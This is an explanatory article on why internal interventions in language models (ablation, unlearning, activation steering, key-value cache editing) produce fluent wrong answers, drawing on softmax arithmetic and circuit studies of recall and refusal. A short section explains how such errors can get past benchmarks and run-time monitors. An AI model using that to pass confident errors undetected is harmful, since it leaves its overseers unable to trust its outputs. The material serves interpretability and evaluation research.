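# Why internal interventions in language models produce convincing wrong answers instead of visible failures

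## What internal interventions are and what their failures look like

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most people change its behaviour by changing the prompt, the text they give it. An internal intervention instead changes numbers inside the model: the weights set during training, the activations it computes as it runs, or the cache of intermediate results from a conversation. Researchers do this to learn how models work. Developers do it to cut running costs, remove private or dangerous material, or adjust a model's behaviour.

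Many of these changes remove information, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect. A database that has lost a record returns an empty result, but a language model's last step still ranks every possible next piece of text, whatever information is left, and one always ranks highest. The reply may then be a plausible wrong name in a well-formed sentence, and a person who doesn't already know the answer has no reason to doubt it.

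### From prompt to next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word by giving every candidate a probability. In the book's example, the model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33 and "your" at 0.15. The program picks one word, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are single tokens, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27.

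Language models answer factual questions the same way. Training texts contain many questions followed by answers, so after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is very likely, and after "Charles" the token "Darwin" is very likely. The model has no separate step that checks the name against a record.

Inside the network, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers, and 16,384 numbers per vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability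 for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and f(l) is what the feedforward part adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this view of the network in detail in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a standard model, the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and positions. An intervention at one point therefore affects the answer by changing the sums that later components take as input, and those components go on computing as usual.

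Cache editing acts directly on attention, which each layer performs with many heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head at the word "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road". Only attention moves information between positions, so in the Darwin question, attention heads have to carry something about the book's title to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

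The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token has access to the earlier conversation only through this cache.

After the last layer, the program multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Only the gaps between logits matter, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and it appears only when decoding picks its first token over the names.

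### Four kinds of intervention

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, sorts the practical uses of this work into alignment (safer and fairer behaviour), capability and efficiency. The same technique often serves more than one of these purposes, and an engineer trying to save memory can accidentally delete a fact as thoroughly as a researcher doing so on purpose.

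Ablation switches off a component by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the input. A researcher who suspects that an attention head passes on the book's title can overwrite that head's output and see whether "Charles" is still the model's top prediction. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on another randomly chosen prompt.

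*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing a component's output: deletion, the loss of what the component contributed, and spoofing, where the replacement value inserts something false. A spoofed network may process the prompt as if it were a different prompt, and one would then expect a fluent answer to the wrong question, such as the author of some other book. The inserted value may also clash with what the other components supply, a combination training never covered, which makes later activations incoherent and possibly the output too. Neither result shows how the model behaves when it only lacks a piece of information. Spoofing can account for much of the damage, so the choice of replacement value matters. On a name-completion task in GPT-2-small, the best constant replacement Li and Janson could find did about 11% as much damage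 as zeroing for the median component.

Unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never been exposed to chosen material. The reasons that Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list are privacy law, copyright, and knowledge that helps people do harm. Retraining from scratch without the material would achieve this but costs too much, so developers adjust the finished model. A common baseline, gradient ascent, runs the usual training objective in reverse on the texts to forget. Applied to texts about Darwin's authorship, it would push "Charles" down after the question and leave open what should come up in its place. Other methods train the model towards replies picked in advance that do not disclose the material. Model editing, a neighbouring technique, has a definite new fact as its target. (Some methods that go by the name of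 unlearning only adjust the prompt or the output, and those are not internal interventions.)

A model that had never read who wrote *The Origin of Species* might well guess fluently. If the goal of unlearning is to match that model, naming someone other than Darwin can count as success. Qiu and colleagues observe that retraining a large model for comparison is generally infeasible, so they use the looser goal that the model should no longer hold the chosen content and should keep everything else. That goal does not specify whether the model should guess or decline, so the developer has to decide that separately.

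Activation steering adds, subtracts or rotates a direction in the model's activations while it runs. To make replies more cheerful, a developer can average the activations on cheerful texts, subtract the average on gloomy ones, and add the difference to the residual stream. In a typical set-up, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales such a difference to unit length, multiplies it by a strength factor and adds it at layer 40 at every token. It also includes a run at strength zero to catch differences caused by the serving software. Directional ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) covers both addition and ablation.

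Steering appeals to developers because it usually needs less data than further training, leaves the weights unchanged and adds little computation at run time, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. However, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the source of the activations substantially changes how well steering works. An intervention can also remove information by accident. For example, a direction meant for tone may overlap with whatever distinguishes Darwin from other naturalists in the model's activations.

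Cache editing deletes, masks, scales or overwrites entries of the key-value cache, usually to save memory. The cache grows with every token, and *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) puts its size at tens or even hundreds of gigabytes for long texts. Eviction methods discard the entries that seem dispensable. Many keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far, while the method in *Back from the Future* (2026) drops tokens that the model can predict well from the text that came after them. Methods that rank entries by importance rely on a prediction of which ones later questions will need. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, argue that this prediction is fragile because the set of important entries changes during generation. Suppose a user pastes in a long library catalogue and forty pages later asks who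 wrote *The Origin of Species*, according to the catalogue. If that line received little attention until then, its entries may already have been discarded. A developer could also edit the cache to withdraw a mistaken statement without processing the whole conversation again.

### Six outcomes

Suppose the unmodified model answers "Charles Darwin", and someone then removes information relevant to the question. The stale answer in the table comes from a slightly different case, in which the conversation contained a catalogue record that wrongly named Thomas Huxley and a developer deleted that record from the cache.

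| Outcome | Reply to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute answer | "Alfred Russel Wallace." | The link to Darwin no longer works and another name scores highest. |
| Stale answer | "Thomas Huxley." | Traces of the deleted record survive elsewhere in the cache. |
| Correct answer by another route | "Charles Darwin." | One component is off, but another supplies the same name. |
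| Vague or partial answer | "An English naturalist." | General properties of the author survive and the name does not. |
| Refusal | "I don't know." | The opening tokens of a refusal outscore every name. |
| Degenerate text | "The origin the origin of of the" | Later activations no longer support coherent text. |

Deleting a record's entries from the key-value cache can leave traces of the record in the entries for later tokens. Attention heads had already moved some of the record's content to those positions when the model processed the later tokens.

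A researcher cannot always tell from a reply's wording which outcome occurred. "Thomas Huxley" is a stale answer if it still depends on the deleted record, and a substitute answer if Huxley was simply the next name to come up. To find out which, the researcher can repeat the conversation with a different name in the record, delete the record again, and check whether the reply changes with the name. "Charles Darwin" is ambiguous too. After one head is ablated, it probably means that other heads carry the same information. After unlearning aimed at this fact, it more likely means that the fact is still in the weights, which makes the answer stale. But the model might also have inferred the name from retained material about the voyage of the *Beagle*, even though the unlearning removed the fact itself.

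Vague answers are hard to grade. "An English naturalist" describes both Darwin and Wallace, so a grader that requires an exact match marks it wrong, while a lenient one may accept it. Refusals include "I don't know" and "I can't discuss that". They are often what the person removing the information wanted, as long as the model doesn't also start refusing questions it could still answer. Longer replies can mix several outcomes, such as the right author with the wrong year.

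### Three versions of the next-best-guess claim

A natural explanation for the substitute answer is that removing "Darwin" promotes the next-ranked candidate. Versions of this explanation differ greatly in strength, and evidence for a weak version is easily mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

Taken literally, the claim is that the modified model gives the answer that the unmodified model ranked second for the same prompt. To test this, researchers need the original model's logits, and they need to ask both models the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Greedy decoding makes for a cleaner test, since sampling can pick lower-ranked tokens even in an unmodified model.

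A ranking of tokens can also differ from a ranking of answers. For example, the original model might give "Charles" a probability of 0.90, "Darwin" 0.05 and "Alfred" 0.02. "Charles" and "Darwin" can both begin the answer Charles Darwin, so the best rival answer may be Alfred Russel Wallace. It may also be Charles Lyell, whose first name is the same token as Darwin's. Researchers can choose questions whose candidate answers start with different tokens, or score each complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They also need a baseline, because some names are likely guesses for any question about Victorian science. A match between the replacement and the runner-up means little unless it happens more often than a match with the runner-up from a similar but different question. Recording the replacement's rank in the original ordering also helps distinguish a model that reliably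 gives the third-ranked answer from one that gives the three-hundredth.

A weaker version requires only that the replacement be another item of the same type, such as one naturalist for another. Testing this doesn't require logits, but it does require a person or a program to sort the answers, and a definition of "type" fixed in advance, because "person", "scientist" and "Victorian naturalist" would give very different success rates. A model could pass this test and fail the runner-up test on every question, for example by always naming Huxley where the original ranked Wallace second.

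The weakest version is that the replacement is fluent. Human readers can judge this, or a separate language model can measure how probable the text is. For example, "A committee of librarians wrote it in 1962" is fluent. Fluency rules out a visible breakdown, but it isn't evidence that the answer was near the top of the original ranking.

### Hidden from whom

People who describe these errors as silent may have a reader in mind, or a benchmark, or an automatic monitor.

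An error is silent to someone reading a single answer if they can't detect it from the text, which depends on what they know. Most biologists would immediately recognise "Alfred Russel Wallace" as wrong, while a schoolchild might believe it. Degenerate text is the only one of the six outcomes that anyone can recognise as a fault without knowing the subject.

A benchmark score hides errors by averaging. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an intervention, then gets 50 of those wrong and 50 others right. The score is still 80%, although at least 100 answers have changed. Comparing the answers to each question before and after the intervention reveals these changes, but the benchmark may contain no questions about the affected material. A multiple-choice benchmark may also read only the logits for the letters A to D, in which case the score wouldn't show that the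 model can no longer write a sentence.

A run-time monitor works while the model is in use, usually without the correct answer and often without the original model to compare against. It might track the probability of the chosen token, how widely probability is spread over the alternatives, repetition in the text, or patterns in the activations. Researchers often grade such a signal by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. An answer of "Wallace" at a probability of 0.15 could fool the schoolchild but still set off the monitor. The same answer at 0.95 would probably get past both. A wrong answer is a silent error in the full sense when neither the text nor the monitoring signals mark it as wrong.

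## What the arithmetic of next-token prediction predicts

The literal claim that a modified model gives the original model's runner-up is provably true in one idealised case, where an intervention lowers a single logit and changes nothing else. This case lets us calculate exactly when the answer changes and how confident the replacement looks. Real interventions change other logits too, and those changes help explain when to expect a refusal, a different substitute or broken text.

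### Lowering one logit

The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where z(i) is the logit of token i and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit of token k by an amount b. Only one term in the total changes. For every other token the numerator stays the same while the total shrinks, so the new probability is

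p′(i) = p(i) / [1 − p(k)(1 − exp(−b))]

The divisor is the same for every token other than k, so the probabilities of those tokens all grow by the same factor and their order cannot change. As b becomes very large, the divisor approaches 1 − p(k).

A hypothetical model that represents each city name as one token completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at a probability of 0.90, Lyon at 0.05, Marseille at 0.03 and all other tokens at 0.02 combined.

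| Drop in the Paris logit | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2.89 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Complete removal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Under greedy decoding, the answer switches to Lyon once the drop in Paris's logit exceeds ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18, about 2.89. Smaller drops don't change the text. Just past the switch, Paris still has about a third of the probability, so a wrong reply doesn't mean the model has lost the fact.

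Programmers can try this on a real model, since some interfaces let them add a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling, as OpenAI's API reference explains. The addition happens after the network has finished, so it isn't an internal intervention, but it isolates the softmax step. Latitude, which makes the text game AI Dungeon, published probabilities from before and after such a change in *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post from about six months into the GPT-3 beta. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.41. Latitude then lowered that token's logit by 1. By the formula, the natural logarithm of every other probability should rise by 0.30. For the four other tokens in the post, it rose by 0.26 to 0.31, and they kept their order.

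When Latitude pushed "Paris" down by 10, GPT-3 answered "paris" rather than "Lyon", using the two tokens "par" and "is". When Latitude pushed "par" down as well, the output was "France is a country". OpenAI's help page on the same setting has a milder example, in which a model discouraged from writing "pot" in a sentence about soup might write "saucepan". According to its *What happened to Banned Words?*, AI Dungeon dropped a feature built on this method partly because variants of a banned word such as "car" got through, while unrelated words that share its token, such as "cartoon", could become less likely. Blocking a token at the output doesn't change whatever made Paris the answer, so the model can give the same answer in another spelling. An internal intervention that removes the fact should weaken all the spellings together.

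The replacement's apparent confidence depends on how the original model divided the probability not on Paris. After complete removal, the runner-up's probability is its old probability divided by 1 − p(Paris). In the table that comes to 0.50, low enough that it might set off a monitor that watches token probabilities. If Paris still had 0.90 but Lyon had 0.099 and everything else 0.001, removing Paris would put Lyon at 0.99, higher than Paris's original probability. Yes-or-no questions tend to produce this kind of distribution, since nearly all the probability not on "yes" is on "no".

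### Removing evidence instead of an answer

Many interventions act further back, on something the answer depends on, such as a sentence in the conversation. If the missing evidence e could have taken several forms, the best prediction without it averages over them:

p(a | q) = Σ p(e | q) × p(a | q, e)

where q is the question, a is an answer, and the sum runs over the possible forms of e. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which covers methods that explain predictions by deleting inputs, derives this result for a model trained without the missing input. In other words, the prediction returns to a prior, the answer one would expect from the question alone.

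Removing the information behind an answer can produce a different result from blocking the answer's token. Suppose a user's travel notes record that a delegation went to Lyon after a plan to visit Marseille fell through, and the user later asks which French city the delegation visited. With the notes, the model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to Lyon, 0.04 to Marseille and 0.01 to Paris. Blocking "Lyon" makes Marseille the top answer at 0.80. If the notes are deleted instead, the model averages over all the notes such a conversation might have contained, and if 60% of those would have named Paris, Paris becomes the top answer at about 0.60. Because the original model ranked Paris third, a test that looks for the original runner-up would count this reply against the next-best-guess claim, even though Paris is the best guess given the remaining evidence.

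A modified model need not average in this way, because it was not trained to handle the missing evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. Ordinary training data contain no questions with an absent or mismatched image, so the training objective does not determine how a model replies to one. The paper shows that if the model averages over likely images, it answers roughly as if it had seen the most likely one. The averaging is an assumption, but models do behave as though an image were there. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models received questions about images without the images. On average, they confidently described visual details over 60% of the time.

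When a researcher replaces an attention head's output with its average, later layers don't generally turn that average activation into an average prediction. The replacement may even amount to false evidence, which Li and Janson describe as spoofing.

With very little evidence left, the prior becomes crude. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that the matrix that converts the final vector into logits contains a direction that encodes how common each token is. They split the final vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, which turns the prediction into

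p(token | context) ∝ p(token's overall frequency)^λ × (support from the context)

where λ measures the weight on word frequency. In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as coherent text accumulated. It jumped back up where the researchers spliced in an unrelated article, and it stayed high in a small model when they shuffled the tokens. The most frequent tokens are commas, full stops and articles, so a model that lost all its evidence would drift towards those and not towards French cities. Liu and colleagues speculate that other directions hold priors for narrower classes of token, such as numerals. If they are right, a model that has lost a name but still represents that a city belongs there would fall back on common cities.

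Averaging also predicts that a model will be calibrated, meaning its confidence will match its accuracy, as with the 0.60 for Paris. There is evidence against this. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that a vision-language model became severely overconfident when a detailed text description replaced the image. A new image generated from that same description partly restored its calibration. Lost information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the unfamiliar form of the input probably contributed. Unfamiliar activations inside a modified model could distort confidence similarly.

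### Why the rest of the reply stays fluent

Once the model has produced "Lyon", every later token is conditioned on it, so the model is likely to continue with whatever tends to follow a statement about Lyon, perhaps a clause about the Rhône. If the intervention damaged only the link between France and its capital, the model's grammar and its knowledge of Lyon are as good as before. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes more generally that replacing one token with a probable alternative can redirect all the text that follows, as when "Billy woke up in a" continues with "spaceship" instead of "hotel".

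Unmodified models build on their own mistakes too. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false claim to justify it. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning reached the correct final answer 64.5% less often, in relative terms, when the error was in their own reply.

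Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of that gap. Reasoning models see far more such corrections in training, so they are less certain to persist fluently in an error. A model also needs the relevant knowledge to correct itself. The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the experimenter inserted, many of which the models could fix. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves, even when these were presented as the user's. After an intervention has removed the relevant fact, "Wait" may lead to another wrong city.

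### When other outcomes should win

The assumption that only one logit moves almost never holds for an internal intervention, because all the logits come from the same final vector. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens and its final vector has far fewer numbers, so in general no change to the vector can lower one logit without changing others. If each logit changes by its own amount d(i), the new probabilities are proportional to p(i) × exp(d(i)). Lyon's logit is only ln(0.05/0.03), or about 0.51, higher than Marseille's. An intervention aimed at Paris that also lowers Lyon by 0.6 more than Marseille will produce "Marseille" if Paris falls far enough. Reordering the alternatives takes a much smaller change in the logits than displacing the original answer, so the replacement should be the right type of thing more often than it is the exact runner-up.

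Gradient ascent, the common unlearning baseline, departs more systematically from the equal-factor rule. If it is applied directly to the logits, one step against "Paris" raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Lyon therefore gains more than Marseille, and its lead grows with each step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this "squeezing effect", in which most of the displaced probability goes to the alternative that was already most probable. The effect gets stronger as the target becomes less likely, so continuing to train against an answer the model has already stopped giving can make it very confident in the substitute. Actual unlearning updates shared weights, which also changes the logits for other questions.

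Degenerate text requires a larger disturbance than a plausible wrong answer does. Suppose a token that makes no sense after "The capital of France is" starts at a probability of one in a hundred million. Its logit has to gain about 15.4 on Lyon's to overtake it, compared with the 2.89 that Lyon's has to gain on Paris's, though only one of the tens of thousands of nonsensical tokens has to do so. Such large shifts become plausible when an intervention pushes activations outside the range that later layers received in training, because the new ranking of tokens then need not resemble the old one. The effect of an intervention that acts at every token can also compound, because each odd token makes the context less coherent. The shuffled passages in the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggest that incoherent context pushes predictions towards the most common tokens.

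The example would produce a refusal if "I", the start of "I don't know", had a probability of 0.06 and Lyon had 0.03. Removing Paris would then raise the probability of "I" to 0.60. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) relies on earlier evidence that the first generated token largely determines whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. The marker that ends a message is also a token with a logit, so if it ranks second, removing the top token gives the user an empty or truncated reply. In both cases, the same softmax arithmetic makes the runner-up the most likely token. Whether refusals rank above names depends on training and on the circuits that produce both, which the next section describes.

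### Why refusals usually rank low

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and scoring favour guesses over admissions of ignorance. Its analysis of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, treats a language model as a classifier that counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus terms that are small if the model is well calibrated and there are many possible wrong answers. Unlike grammar, strangers' birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

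Later training could teach the model to decline, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the later version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher. When told in the question that declining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini stopped declining almost entirely and its accuracy rose to 21.8%.

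The argument helps explain why a modified model so often produces another name when the first is removed. Ablating a head or deleting cache entries doesn't retrain the model's learned preference for answering. But the argument doesn't explain why the new name would be the original runner-up, and its lower bound doesn't apply to modified models. That bound concerns facts that a model had little chance to learn, whereas models rarely get capital cities wrong without an intervention. It also depends on calibration, which an intervention can destroy.

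Penalising wrong answers would only partly help. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, guessing has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 0.75 for a penalty of 3. A model that applied this rule to its own probabilities would decline when it gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.50 and answer "Lyon" when it gave it 0.99.

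Substitution is avoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, points out that models can abstain when uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues trained vision-language models on examples that ordinary training leaves out, in which blank or mismatched images are paired with replies that decline to answer. Across 15 training configurations, the share of such images that drew an unsupported answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models also declined some questions whose images were valid, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

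## Circuit studies of recall and refusal

When an intervention weakens the support for an answer, the answer that replaces it depends on what the model's other components add to the logits. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. The circuits for factual recall seem to promote many answers that fit the question along with the correct one, so another fitting answer is always available to replace it. Some models also have a circuit that produces "I don't know", but recognising a name can suppress that circuit even when the model lacks the fact.

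### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) process simple factual prompts, using about 1,200 prompts for each model. In a prompt such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", early feedforward layers first gather facts about Jordan at the last token of his name. Attention then carries information about the relation, here playing a sport, to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers attend to the name and extract the requested fact.

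The model collects all kinds of facts about the subject because it does so before it has processed the rest of the prompt. When the researchers converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" into token scores, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, even in cases where an attention layer then ranked it first.

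Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the name across several neighbouring layers. This lowered the probability of the original answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt instead lowered it by 35% to 45%. These figures don't show which answer replaced it.

### The correct answer as a sum

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied the extraction step more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a landmark's country or an athlete's sport. Because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of the model's components, they could estimate how much each head adds to each token's logit. They then split each head's contribution by the tokens it attended to.

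Subject heads attend to the name and promote facts about the person, whatever the question. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, in nearly the same order for every player. For the prompt about Jordan's sport, basketball ranked 31st in the most important relation head's output, below soccer, tennis, football and cricket. Mixed heads do both. The feedforward layers at the last token also promote many sports without favouring the correct one.

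Basketball wins because it gets support from both the name and the relation. Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feedforward parts 30%. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what should happen when one source disappears:

| Contribution to the logit | Basketball | NBA | Soccer | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
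| From the name | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| From the relation | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Without the name's contribution, the model would answer "soccer" for every athlete. That is the right type of answer, but it was not the runner-up, because the runner-up also depended on the name. If the relation's contribution were removed instead, the model would answer "NBA", which is true of Jordan but isn't a sport.

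The rankings in Pythia-2.8b are similarly mixed. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Belgium ranked second and Paris third. After "England has the capital city of", the highest-ranked rival capital on the researchers' list was Kuala Lumpur, in 36th place, so the second-ranked completion was probably not a capital.

Chughtai and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about what the model outputs once the name's contribution is gone. They removed each group of components' direct addition to the logits and measured the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. Removing the subject heads' addition lowered the typical probability of the correct country from about 60% to 17%. The probability of the correct sport fell only from about 51% to 45%, probably because seven of the ten most important heads for sports were mixed heads, which also draw on the name. Removing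 the feedforward addition lowered the probability of the correct sport to about 2%. Components that don't favour the right sport still matter because they raise sports above the rest of the vocabulary.

A test in the larger Pythia-6.9B comes closer. One head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation words. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the player to those words. When they blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. This is the predicted fallback, but it appeared in one head's output, not in the model's answer. The result also suggests that switching off the heads that read the name directly could leave a copy of the fact elsewhere in the prompt.

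### Questions about invented names

A name that was not in the model's training data is a natural case of the missing subject. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared the activations of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 for real scientists and invented ones, such as Halvard Kessler. In a late layer, the activations for real scientists contained associations such as "radioactivity" for Curie and "gravity" for Newton. The activations for invented scientists contained only fragments of names, but the model still answered confidently.

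*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models about invented subjects, for instance which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to. The questions covered 15 relations, and the paper scored each for linearity, roughly how well a single linear function turns the subject's vector into the answer's vector. The more linear the relation, the more often models made up an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The proposed explanation is that a model can apply a linear rule to any subject and always get an answer. If so, removing a fact could lead to a wrong answer for one relation and a refusal for another, even in the same model.

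Fame alone doesn't explain which wrong answer a model falls back on. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director, or someone connected with the film, such as its producer. But in questions about scientists, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The paper attributes the errors to learned links between people and particular institutions, awards or fields. This explanation fits the relation heads better than a general preference for famous names does.

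### A fact in the prompt against a fact in memory

A prompt can also supply the substitute answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and asked for the capital. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others, which made 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time. It gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appear often in its training data.

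The researchers then looked for heads that raised one city's logit relative to the other's. They chose a "memory head" in layer 15 and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7. The model then gave the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the memorised city 4% of the time.

| Pythia-1.4b | City in the prompt | Memorised capital | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 26% | 43% | 31% |
| Memory head reversed | 86.2% | 4% | about 10% |

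In this experiment, weakening memory made the model more likely to give one of the two expected answers. The result implies that when two sources compete, suppressing one leaves the model giving the other's answer. Conversely, if a developer successfully removed the false statement about London from the key-value cache, the model should return to the correct answer, "Warsaw". The experiment doesn't establish that London ranked second on each prompt, since the researchers counted answers without reporting the original ranks. They also designed every prompt to contain a strong rival answer.

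A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it, so the head makes Warsaw less likely. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The method also failed outside geography. On CounterFact, a dataset that includes companies, names and dates, the same settings reduced both memorised answers and answers from the prompt, and more replies matched neither. The memory head mostly promotes geographical words, so it was probably the wrong component to change for these questions.

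### How recognition affects refusal

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer. To find out what determines which it outputs, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name.

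Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. For example, an unknown-entity feature was active on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and a known-entity feature was active on "Yellow Submarine".

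The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them only slightly. Editing the weights so that no component could write the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals sharply, which shows that an internal intervention can remove the signal behind "I don't know" and leave the model answering. The two larger models showed similar but weaker effects. These experiments show that the directions can affect refusal, but not how much they normally do, because the steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they modified.

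Recognition also affects recall. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced attention from fact-extracting heads to the name, even for entities whose facts the model could normally recall. In one example, with the direction added, the model refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. An intervention that damages recognition could therefore make a model refuse questions about facts still in its weights.

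Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They graphed how features influence one another and the first word of a reply. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant something, but features for known entities and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it was sorry but had no definite record of him. Features for sports were also promoting the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the features for known entities and answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

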